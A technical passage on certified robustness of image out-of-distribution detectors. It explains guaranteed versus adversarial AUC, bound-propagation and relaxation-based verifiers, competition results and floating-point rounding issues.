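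Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that targets ROSS directly by averaging gradients over the random noise. In a test with five noisy copies at 4/255, it left the AUC about 3 points higher than the ordinary attack did. They conclude that the ordinary attack is the better test at this noise level because its gradients are more precise, and they add that query-based attacks could not reliably lower the score within 8/255. But an adaptive attack can start from the image that the ordinary attack found and replace it only with a better one, so it should never do worse, apart from chance variation in the noise. The 3-point shortfall shows that the adaptive attack was poorly optimised, and a better one could push the AUC of ROSS below the published figures.

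## Guaranteed AUC: from a bound on each input to a bound on the AUC

The guaranteed AUC is a lower bound on the worst-case AUC. It is computed from a proof that no point in each perturbation ball scores above a certain value. An attack instead searches each ball for a high-scoring point, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case AUC. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) call the guaranteed AUC the certified AUC in *Make Sure You're Unsure*.

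### The proof

Suppose a method takes an OOD input $z$ and returns a number $U(z)$ that is at least as large as the detection score anywhere in the ball around $z$:

$$U(z) \;\ge\; \max_{z' \in B_\varepsilon(z)} S(z')$$

A certified upper bound is a limit that a detector's confidence provably cannot exceed on any image within a given distance of an input. The usual way to compute one is to pass lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to no CIFAR-10 class. One of their detectors provably keeps its confidence below 22.7% on every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 of that photograph.

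Now pair $z$ with an ID input $x$. If $S(x) > U(z)$, then $x$ outscores every point in the ball, and the pair stays correctly ordered whatever the attacker does. If $S(x) \le U(z)$, the pair may still be safe, but we have no proof, so we count it as lost. The guaranteed AUC is the share of pairs with a proof:

$$\mathrm{GAUC} = \frac{\#\{(x, z) : S(x) > U(z)\}}{m\,n}$$

Every pair in this count also survives the worst case, so the guaranteed AUC can't exceed the worst-case AUC. An attack can only fall short of the true maximum, so the adversarial AUC errs in the other direction. Together these give

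$$\text{guaranteed AUC} \;\le\; \text{worst-case AUC} \;\le\; \text{adversarial AUC}$$

The original image lies in its own ball too, so the worst-case AUC is also no higher than the clean AUC.

In the running example, the ID scores are 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60. Suppose a stronger attack than the earlier one reaches OOD scores of 0.97, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.30, while a verifier returns bounds of 1.00, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.50:

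| OOD scores used | Values | Correct pairs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.97, 0.75, 0.45, 0.30 | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| True maxima | 0.97, 0.85, 0.45, 0.30 | 11 of 16 | 68.75% |
| Certified bounds | 1.00, 0.90, 0.65, 0.50 | 9 of 16 | 56.25% |

In practice nobody knows the middle row. The other two rows prove that the worst-case AUC lies between 56.25% and 75%.

All four bounds in the example are loose, but only two of them lower the guaranteed AUC. The bound of 0.65 loses a pair because the ID score 0.60 lies between it and the true maximum of 0.45. The bound of 1.00 loses a pair because of the ID score 0.99. The other two bounds lose no pairs, because no ID score lies between 0.30 and 0.50 or between 0.85 and 0.90. How tight a bound needs to be therefore depends on where the ID scores are.

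The proof assumes nothing about the network, the norm or the attacker's method, so it covers any attack that stays inside the ball, including future ones.

### The procedure

For a fixed detector, norm, radius and pair of test sets, the calculation is short:

1. Compute the score $S(x)$ of each of the $m$ ID inputs, unperturbed, and sort these scores.
2. Compute the certified upper bound $U(z)$ for each of the $n$ OOD inputs.
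3. For each $U(z)$, count the ID scores strictly above it.
4. Add up the counts and divide by $mn$.

The second step takes the most computation, and it runs once per OOD input because the bound doesn't depend on the ID input in the pair. With 10,000 ID images and 10,000 OOD images, there are 100 million pairs but only 10,000 bounds to compute. Interval arithmetic takes little enough computation that Bitterwolf and colleagues certified their full test sets, whereas they attacked at most 1,000 images per dataset.

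### Why some detectors get zero

Confidence is at most 100%, so 100% is always a valid upper bound, but no ID input can score strictly higher. A detector with no better known bound therefore gets a guaranteed AUC of 0, however well it resists attacks. For example, Meinke and colleagues list a guaranteed AUC of 0 for the released CIFAR-10 model of ACET, which held up well under their attacks.

A detector with a certificate can also have a guaranteed AUC of 0. CCU, an earlier method, adds simple density models of the ID and OOD data to a classifier and has proven limits on its confidence far from the training data. Those limits use a distance adapted to the data, so to convert them into ℓ∞ guarantees, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to take an ellipsoid large enough to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball. The ellipsoid was so large that, even around pure noise images, the bound on CCU's confidence exceeded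 its highest confidence on any ID test image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CCU's AUC against noise was 100% with and without an attack, but its guaranteed AUC was 0.

The clearest evidence that a zero need not reflect a weakness in the detector comes from applying two verifiers to the same network. Berrada and colleagues studied networks with random weights or random dropout, whose predictions average over the randomness. Nobody had trained these networks to be easy to certify. The OOD inputs were letters for the digit classifiers and CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 classifier:

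| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Guaranteed AUC, basic verifier | Guaranteed AUC, tighter verifier | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network, digits | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Small dense network, digits | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| LeNet, digits | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet, digits | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-64, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

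For LeNet at a radius of 0.01, the basic verifier gave a lower bound of 0, which did not rule out an attack that misorders every pair. The tighter verifier ruled it out by proving that at least 29.8% of pairs stay correctly ordered under any perturbation within the ball. Both lower bounds are valid, but the higher one is more informative. With several verifiers available, we can take the smallest bound for each OOD input and do at least as well as the best of them.

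An adversarial AUC near zero is much stronger evidence against a detector, because it comes with actual images that fool it.

### What a gap can mean

When the guaranteed and adversarial AUCs nearly coincide, we know the worst-case AUC almost exactly. Meinke and colleagues achieved this with ProoD, a detector that combines an ordinary classifier with a small second network trained to separate ID from OOD inputs certifiably. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its guaranteed AUC was 46.1% and its adversarial AUC 46.8%. The gap was at most 1.4 points across all the OOD datasets in their main comparison, so a stronger attack or a tighter verifier could change these AUCs only slightly.

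A wide gap is harder to interpret, since the bound may be loose, the attack may be weak, or both. A second evaluation sometimes helps. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, trains a classifier to have low certified bounds on outliers. For one GOOD model on CIFAR-10, they reported a guaranteed AUC of 42.3% against CIFAR-100 and an adversarial AUC of 48.2%. Meinke and colleagues later evaluated the released model and got almost the same guaranteed AUC, 42.5%, but an adversarial AUC of 63.9%. The two adversarial figures may come from different samples of 1,000 images, but this can't plausibly explain a difference of nearly 16 points, so most of the gap in the later evaluation must come from a weaker attack.

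Against uniform noise, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was 35.0% and its adversarial AUC was 94.7%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a more powerful attack could lower the adversarial AUC. A loose bound is at least as likely to explain the gap, because the certificate relies entirely on the small second network, which barely separates noise from CIFAR-10 even without an attack (an AUC of 53.8%). ProoD detects noise mostly through its classifier, which does not contribute to the certificate.

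The same ambiguity affects attempts to improve on ProoD. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) placed a denoising model in front of ProoD's classifier and kept the certified second network. Averaged over their OOD datasets for CIFAR-10, the adversarial AUC rose from 64.2% to 83.2%, while the ℓ∞ guaranteed AUC stayed at 59.5%. The denoiser may have made the detector more robust, but it also adds random noise to each input, which makes gradients unreliable and, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, weakens standard attacks. We can't tell from the unchanged guarantee which of these explains the higher adversarial AUC.

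Comparing adversarial AUCs at different radii can also suggest that an attack missed the worst case. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the worst-case AUC cannot rise as the radius grows. For the small dense network in the table above, the adversarial AUC rose from 86.9% to 88.8% when the radius went from 0.01 to 0.05. Random variation in the network's output may explain part of the rise, but the attack at the larger radius probably missed points that the attack at the smaller radius had found.

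### A check for errors

If a guaranteed AUC is higher than the adversarial AUC for the same data, score and ball, at least one of them is wrong. Franco and colleagues report such a pair for a version of ATOM that they retrained on CIFAR-10, with an average ℓ∞ guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an average adversarial AUC of 62.8%, both at a radius of 0.01. Averaging over datasets can't explain this, because the guaranteed AUC should be no higher than the adversarial AUC on each dataset, and therefore on average.

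The guaranteed figure is almost certainly the wrong one. ATOM's training provides no certificate, and the same paper gives the released ATOM model a guaranteed AUC of 0. The FPR95 figures also support this. A guaranteed FPR95 is an upper bound on the share of OOD inputs accepted, so it should be at least as high as the clean FPR95, but the retrained ATOM has a guaranteed FPR95 of 0% and a clean FPR95 of 8.7%.

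When the two figures come from different images, a guaranteed AUC from a full test set could exceed an adversarial AUC from a random subset of 1,000 OOD images by about 1.6 percentage points without any mistake. That is the largest standard error the subset's AUC can have if the ID scores are fixed, because the AUC is then an average over OOD images of a number between 0 and 1.

The bounds can be wrong even if the check passes. Suppose a faulty verifier in the running example returned 0.40 instead of 0.65 for the third OOD input. The guaranteed AUC would become 10/16, or 62.5%, which is still below the adversarial AUC of 75%. But the attack reached a score of 0.45 on that input, so the bound of 0.40 is false. Comparing the attacked score with the bound for each image catches errors like this that comparing the two AUCs can miss.

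### When the attacker can also change ID inputs

The guaranteed AUC leaves the ID scores as they are. If an attacker may perturb ID inputs too, we also need a certified lower bound $L(x)$, a number that the score of $x$ provably can't fall below anywhere in its ball. The two-sided guaranteed AUC is then

$$\frac{\#\{(x, z) : L(x) > U(z)\}}{m\,n}$$

In the earlier example of a two-sided attack, the ID scores could fall to 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.35, which left 8 of 16 pairs in order. If a verifier proves lower bounds of 0.85, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 on these scores, only 3 of the 16 pairs are provably in order, which gives a two-sided guaranteed AUC of 18.75%. Looseness in both the ID and OOD bounds now lowers the guaranteed AUC. The one-sided guaranteed AUC of 56.25% cannot be used instead, because it is higher than the true two-sided worst case of 50%.

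Franco and colleagues also report an ℓ2 guaranteed AUC that uses certificates for both ID and OOD inputs, but it isn't a valid lower bound. They use certified upper bounds for both kinds of input, although an attacker would lower the ID scores. They also give a score of 0 to every input that their method fails to certify, which is safe for an ID input but is the most favourable score possible for an OOD input. If certification failed for the highest-scoring OOD input in the running example, this rule would count all four of its pairs as correct, though the attack leaves only one correct. Their ℓ2 figure of 97.2% for the released CIFAR-10 ATOM model is therefore not a guarantee on the worst-case AUC.

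Useful bounds on both ID and OOD inputs are difficult to get. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) examined classifiers that output a distribution over class probabilities and use its spread to recognise OOD inputs. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is related to the AUC. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, one such model, PostNet, scored 81.8% on clean images. Attacks with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 reduced this to 22.4% when applied to the ID images and 23.3% when applied to the OOD images.

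They then fixed a threshold for each model and used random noise to certify accept-or-reject decisions. At the lowest noise level, PostNet's decisions were both correct and certified on 99.3% of OOD images but only 23.6% of ID images. PriorNet's were correct and certified on 3.7% of OOD images and 83.2% of ID images. These percentages imply a lower bound on a two-sided AUC, because every ID input certified to stay above the threshold outscores every OOD input certified to stay below it. The bound is the product of a model's two percentages, which is about 23% for PostNet and 3% for PriorNet. It holds only while each image stays within its own certified radius, which differs from image to image.

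### Other guarantees

Certified classification accuracy is the share of ID test images that a classifier provably labels correctly everywhere in the ball. It measures labels on ID inputs, while the guaranteed AUC measures the order of scores when OOD inputs are altered, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Franco and colleagues found that attacks of radius 2/255 (about 0.008) cut ProoD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 2.7%, so its certified accuracy at that radius is at most 2.7%. Yet its guaranteed AUC, averaged over their OOD datasets, was 59.6% at the larger radius of 0.01. Conversely, a classifier could have provably stable labels on every ID image and still be 100% confident on every OOD image.

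A per-input certificate applies to one image and doesn't depend on ID data. The 22.7% limit for the chimpanzee, for example, proves that a detector with a threshold above 22.7% rejects every image in the ball around that image. The guaranteed AUC combines many such certificates into one number, but loses details such as which images have useful bounds and how high those bounds are.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives a third kind of guarantee, which covers future inputs. Its example is a biologist who identifies insects in freshwater samples, where unknown species sometimes turn up. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, with high probability over the data collected, the detection rate is close to a chosen target. The method needs a clean sample of known species and an unlabelled mixed sample in which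 a fraction $\alpha$ of the insects belong to unknown species. The biologist must know $\alpha$ or an upper bound on it.

The method gives every insect an anomaly score, higher for stranger inputs. For a threshold $u$, let $F_0(u)$, $F_m(u)$ and $F_a(u)$ be the shares of known, mixed and unknown insects that score at most $u$. The mixed share is a weighted average of the other two, so

$$F_a(u) = \frac{F_m(u) - (1-\alpha)F_0(u)}{\alpha}$$

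If $\alpha$ is 10%, and 50% of the clean sample and 46% of the mixed sample lie below some threshold, then $F_a$ = (0.46 − 0.45)/0.1 = 10%. Raising an alarm above that threshold would catch an estimated 90% of unknown insects, and the estimate requires no labelled examples of them. The algorithm picks the highest threshold at which the estimated miss rate is at most $q$.

Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling errors, so rare unknowns require a lot of data. Liu and colleagues prove that the true detection rate is at least $1 - q - t$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if each sample contains more than

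$$\frac{1}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

inputs. For a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% probability, using $q$ = $t$ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,900 inputs per sample if half of the mixed sample is unknown, and about 315,000 if a tenth is. The guarantee holds even for a poor anomaly score, which only leads to more false alarms. A poor detection score, by contrast, directly lowers the guaranteed AUC.

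The PAC guarantee assumes that future unknown inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. An attacker who alters inputs to look familiar breaks that assumption. The guaranteed AUC accounts for such an attacker but applies only to the test images used to compute it. Bitterwolf and colleagues regard the two guarantees as not directly comparable, since the PAC guarantee concerns whole distributions while the guaranteed AUC concerns individual data points.

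The threshold algorithm and the certified upper bounds $U(z)$ could be combined, at least in principle. Running the algorithm on the bounds, with a low bound treated as a sign of an anomaly, would give a threshold that, with high probability, lies above the bounds of at least 90% of future OOD inputs. The detection score would then stay below the threshold throughout those inputs' balls, so the detector would reject them even after an attack. This would still require a large mixed sample that no attacker had altered, and loose bounds would raise the threshold and cause more false alarms.

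## Computing a bound on the detection score over all small perturbations

A guaranteed AUC requires a certified upper bound $U(z)$ on the score for every OOD input $z$. The fastest method takes little more computation than running the network twice. An exact search finds the true maximum score in the perturbation ball, but it may never finish on a network of practical size. Most verifiers need an amount of computation between these two.

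### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds on every activation in the network, one layer at a time. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around an image $x$, the input bounds are $x - \varepsilon$ and $x + \varepsilon$, clipped to the pixel range $[0, 1]$.

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. An output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Swapping the limits gives the smallest output. Let $W_+$ be the matrix $W$ with its negative entries set to zero, and $W_-$ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Meinke and colleagues write the limits after layer $l$ as

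$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big)$$

$$\underline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits on its output. The last layer has no ReLU, and its limits are bounds on the network's output.

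Take a network with two inputs and the output

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 + 0.1)$$

and let both inputs be 0.5 with a radius of 0.1, so that each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first unit receives at most 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 and at least 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1. After the ReLU, its value lies between 0 and 0.3. The second unit has the same limits, so IBP concludes that $g$ is at most 0.6.

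The true maximum is 0.3. The first unit reaches 0.3 only at $x_1$ = 0.6 and $x_2$ = 0.4, where the second unit is 0. IBP computes a separate interval for each unit without tracking how the units depend on each other, so it adds two maxima that occur at different inputs.

This error builds up with depth. Each affine layer multiplies the half-widths of its input intervals by the absolute values of the weights and sums the results. A unit with 100 inputs, each with a weight of ±0.1 and a half-width of 0.01, has a half-width of 0.1, ten times as large. In the first layer this interval is exact, because some image in the ball takes the unit to each limit. Later layers combine limits that no single image can reach together, and then widen the result again. Meinke and colleagues note that IBP is loose on all but rather shallow networks for this reason.

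### From logits to confidence

When the detection score is confidence, one more step turns bounds inside the network into a bound on the largest softmax probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $\exp f_k(x)$ expresses the probability of class $k$ through logit differences:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(f_k(x) - f_l(x))}}$$

If $D_{kl}$ is an upper bound on $f_k - f_l$ over the whole ball, then $p_k$ is at most

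$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-D_{kl}}}$$

there, and the largest of these values over all classes $k$ is a certified upper bound on the confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues use this formula for their guaranteed AUCs. With ten classes and every $D_{kl}$ equal to 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or about 0.232.

They bound the differences between logits directly instead of subtracting one logit's lower limit from another's upper limit. Suppose a hidden unit $h$ lies between 0 and 5, and two logits are $2h$ and $2h - 1$. Bounding each logit separately gives an upper limit of 10 − (−1) = 11 on their difference, although the difference is always 1. Subtracting the two rows of the final weight matrix first cancels $h$, so the interval formula gives exactly 1.

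During training, Bitterwolf and colleagues use a looser bound because the tighter one causes numerical problems when the differences are very large. They replace every term in the denominator, including the 1, with the smallest term, which gives $e^{D}/K$, where $D$ is the largest difference bound. In the example, this is $e/10$, or about 0.272. If all the differences were bounded by 5, the tighter formula would give 0.943 and the looser one 14.8. A bound above 1 places no limit on a probability, but training can still reduce it.

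With ten classes there are 90 differences between distinct logits, and with 1,000 classes there are 999,000. Meinke and colleagues avoid this growth by bounding a single output of ProoD's small second network. Even with exact bounds on all the differences, the formula can also overstate the confidence, because each $D_{kl}$ may be reached at a different image.

IBP is nearly useless on networks not trained for it. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied it to ordinary classifiers and to those trained with outlier exposure, CEDA or ACET, on three ID datasets with four OOD datasets each. The guaranteed AUC was 0 in all 48 cases, even for the digit classifier trained with outlier exposure, whose AUC against uniform noise stayed at 100% under attack. Two remedies are to train the network so that its intervals stay narrow, as GOOD and ProoD do, and to use a verifier that computes tighter bounds.

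### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU by straight lines that lie above and below it. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The right-hand side is the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph on that interval. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 bounds the ReLU from below. A unit whose interval doesn't contain zero needs no approximation, because the ReLU is already linear there.

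The verifier starts at the output and works backwards, substituting the appropriate line for each unit, until it has a bound $a \cdot x + c$ that is linear in the pixel values. The maximum of this bound over an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ is $a \cdot x + c + \varepsilon\sum_i |a_i|$. Terms that depend on the same pixel can cancel during the substitution. In the example above, each unit's input $z$ lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the upper line is $0.75z + 0.075$. The two inputs always add up to 0.2, since $x_1 - x_2$ cancels, so the bound on $g$ is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.3. This is the exact maximum, whereas IBP gave 0.6.

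*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of this method, α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so poor tuning makes the bound looser but never invalid.

A second small network shows where straight lines fail. Keep the same inputs and radius, and let

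$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both units now receive values between −0.2 and 0.2, so IBP gives an upper bound of 0.4 on $h$. The upper line for each unit is $0.5z + 0.1$, and the two lines sum to $0.5(2x_1 - 1) + 0.2$, which is at most 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2, because $h$ equals $2x_1 - 1$ when both units are active and equals the active unit's value when only one is.

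### Semidefinite and doubly non-negative relaxations

Equivalently, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ exactly when $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$. The third condition multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem hard. A semidefinite relaxation treats each such product as a new unknown and collects the products in a matrix. It requires only that this matrix be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of true products is. In effect, the conditions have to hold on average over a mixture of imaginary network states, but not in each state.

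For the second network this gives a bound of $(1 + \sqrt{2})/10$, or about 0.241. One half of the mixture has inputs (0.6, 0.6) and unit values of 0.171 and 0.071, although the real network would give 0.2 and 0. The other half has inputs (0.6, 0.4) and the same two unit values swapped. The network cannot produce either state, but their averages satisfy all the conditions.

A doubly non-negative relaxation adds the rule that the product of two non-negative quantities is also non-negative. The mixture breaks this rule because $y - z$ should be at least 0 for both units, but the product of the two values is about −0.002 on average. The added rule therefore excludes the solution that gave 0.241.

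Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tested this relaxation on networks with random weights. It was exact in all but two instances, whereas the ordinary semidefinite bound got looser as the networks grew wider and deeper. But the networks were tiny, with two inputs, ten hidden units and one output in the basic test. It is not yet known whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

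The main obstacle is the time and memory the computation needs. Standard solvers take time proportional to the cube of the matrix size at every iteration, and on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units each, the solver ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues represent the large matrix by a factor with only two columns, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the network's size. Their method found the relaxation's best value in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the architecture.

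The shortcut complicates certification because the smaller problem has local optima. A solver that stops at one may return a number below the true maximum, which isn't an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues devised a check for whether a solution is a global optimum, and in their tests it never accepted one that wasn't. However, they ran the check by solving another semidefinite problem of the original size, so a certified bound from their method is as hard to get as before, until someone finds a faster way to run the check.

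### Branch and bound

Exact verifiers remove the approximation by splitting into cases according to whether a unit is active. In the second network, if the second unit is inactive, the line for the first unit gives a bound of 0.2. If the second unit is active, the linear bound is still 0.3, so the verifier splits again on the first unit. Then $h = 2x_1 - 1$ if both units are active and $h = x_1 - x_2$ if only the second is, and each is at most 0.2. These three cases cover every input in the ball, so the maximum is 0.2.

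This procedure is called branch and bound. It splits only where the current bound is too loose, but in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every unit whose input can have either sign. Mixed-integer programming represents each such unit by a yes-or-no variable and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver, but it has the same difficulty. If either method is stopped early, the largest bound among the cases still open is valid, though it may be looser than the bound from a full run.

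### How far verifiers scale

Chiu and colleagues say that full semidefinite methods are practical up to about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation scales to millions. Their method brings some of the tightness of semidefinite methods to bound propagation. It targets ℓ2 balls, which boxes fit poorly because the corners of the box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, supplemented the box with an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. The new method also keeps the tilted shape that a layer's weights produce.

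They measured certified classification accuracy, under the name of verified accuracy. Detection needs a different final quantity, but the verifier bounds differences between logits in both cases. These are the results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 32/255 (about 0.125), where attacks show that no verifier can exceed 63.5%:

| Method | Verified accuracy | Seconds per image |
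|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN (linear) | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| SDP-CROWN | 9% | 8.0 |
| β-CROWN (linear, branch and bound) | 12.5% | 122 |
| Affine-image SDP-CROWN | 39.5% | 25 |
| The same with branch and bound | 49% | 49 |

Using a better relaxation tightened the bound more than adding case-splitting to a weak one, and took a fifth of the time. The gaps should be smaller for the ℓ∞ balls used in most certified detection, where bound propagation works much better.

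Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won the annual competition. It combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, adds extra constraints called cutting planes, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

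The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters. Some of its test questions allow changes to a single pixel, and others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Architecture matters as much as size. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images with about 60% accuracy. They have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers kept them small to make them easier to verify. Transformers are hard to verify, and the pretrained ones used to get the best clean detection results are far larger.

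In practice, the time per image limits the computation of a guaranteed AUC. The competition allows 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 image. At that rate, bounding 10,000 OOD images would take one machine more than 11 days, even if each image needed only one query. Competition verifiers also return only yes or no, whereas the AUC calculation uses a number for each OOD image. One query per image can still give a lower bound on the AUC if it checks whether the image's confidence can reach a threshold $t$ anywhere in the ball. If 80% of ID inputs score above $t$ and the verifier proves that 70% of OOD inputs stay below it, then the ID input scores higher in at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, whatever the perturbation within the ball.

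### Verifying detectors with random layers

Berrada and colleagues designed their tighter verifier to handle networks with random weights or dropout. Plain bound propagation has to allow for the worst draw of the random weights, so its bounds are very loose.

Their method, the functional Lagrangian, splits the problem into one small maximisation per layer. Let $x_0$ be the input, $x_{k+1} = \pi_k(x_k)$ the output of each layer, and $c(x_L)$ the probability of one class after $L$ layers. For any functions $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_L$,

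$$c(x_L) = \big[c(x_L) - \lambda_L(x_L)\big] + \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\big[\lambda_{k+1}(\pi_k(x_k)) - \lambda_k(x_k)\big] + \lambda_1(\pi_0(x_0))$$

because all the added terms cancel. Each part on the right depends on only one $x_k$. The verifier maximises every part separately, with each $x_k$ free to take any value within limits from an earlier round of bound propagation. The separate maxima may belong to different inputs, so their sum can only be too high, and it is a valid upper bound whatever the functions are. For a random layer, the average of $\lambda_{k+1}$ over the randomness replaces its value.

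Gradient steps then adjust the functions to lower the bound. Perfectly chosen functions make the bound exact, but finding them is as hard as the original problem. Berrada and colleagues use linear functions, for which the middle parts have simple formulas. On an ordinary network with a linear output, using linear functions would be equivalent to a linear relaxation, and quadratic functions would lead to a semidefinite relaxation.

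Here the output is a softmax probability, which the method keeps intact in the first bracket instead of bounding it through logit differences. The method finds the exact maximum of that bracket by considering each logit at its lower limit, at its upper limit, and in between. With ten classes there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations, which a cluster of processors can handle in milliseconds. With 100 classes there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the method as it stands can't certify a CIFAR-100 or ImageNet classifier.

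Berrada and colleagues timed both verifiers on 500 OOD images per test:

| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | Median seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network, digits | 0.03 | 38.5% | 53.1% | 40 + 37 |
| LeNet, digits | 0.03 | 0.0% | 14.1% | 52 + 51 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 51 + 35 |
| VGG-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.8% | 82 + 41 |

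The second number in the last column is the extra time for the functional Lagrangian. For the larger VGG-64, bound propagation took 372 seconds per image and the functional Lagrangian added 49, so the improvement takes little extra time once the layer limits are available. But the result depends heavily on those limits, which Berrada and colleagues name as a main weakness.

These guarantees are modest. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. GOOD's guaranteed AUC of 42.3% on the same pair of datasets holds at ten times that radius, and Meinke and colleagues judge the guarantees from certified training significantly better. The certificates also apply to the exact average over the random weights, and a detector that averages a limited number of random passes may give a slightly different score.

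In a separate experiment, Berrada and colleagues replaced the attacker with random noise of any distribution, provided that it is independent across pixels, averages zero and never exceeds 0.04 in size. On a digit classifier, a bound that used only the maximum size of the noise gave a guaranteed AUC of 5.4%. Adding an exponential term to the first function $\lambda_1$ let the verifier also use the independence and zero mean, which raised the guaranteed AUC to 23.2% and took about 16 minutes per image. An attacker who chooses all the pixel changes together can do more damage than independent noise, so 23.2% is not a lower bound on the worst-case AUC.

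### Rounding errors

All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right. It rounds 1.004 to 1.00 after each addition and returns 1.00, although the exact sum is 1.008. If the proof uses this sum as an upper bound, the computed value is too low.

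Sound software rounds every upper limit up and every lower limit down. The same machine would then compute 1.01 after the first addition and 1.02 after the second, so its upper limit would be slightly loose but valid. PyRAT, which took third place in the competition, offers this kind of soundness when it runs on a CPU.

*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same gap in certificates that use zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove a property of its network without revealing the weights. The cryptography works with whole numbers in a finite range, so programs represent decimals with a fixed number of digits and lose more precision than usual. Azkaban provides interval operations for inner products and division that remain valid in this arithmetic, and it handles dense and convolutional networks.

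Even if the verifier rounds soundly, the deployed network also rounds, and its output can depend on the software, the hardware and the order of additions. Ladner and colleagues faced this problem when judging counterexamples, the inputs that a tool submits to show that a property fails. Earlier competitions accepted small violations of the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both answers could count as correct.

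In 2026 the organisers required inputs to meet the limits exactly and recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output still earned points, but it could not be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. The organisers acknowledge that no verdict on cases this close to the boundary holds for every implementation.

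In the AUC calculation, rounding can affect only pairs in which the ID score barely exceeds the certified bound. A simple precaution is to count a pair only if the gap is larger than a margin that covers the possible error, such as 0.0001. This excludes few pairs when the scores are well spread out, but many more when both the ID scores and the bounds are just below 100%, as they are for overconfident networks. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 17.

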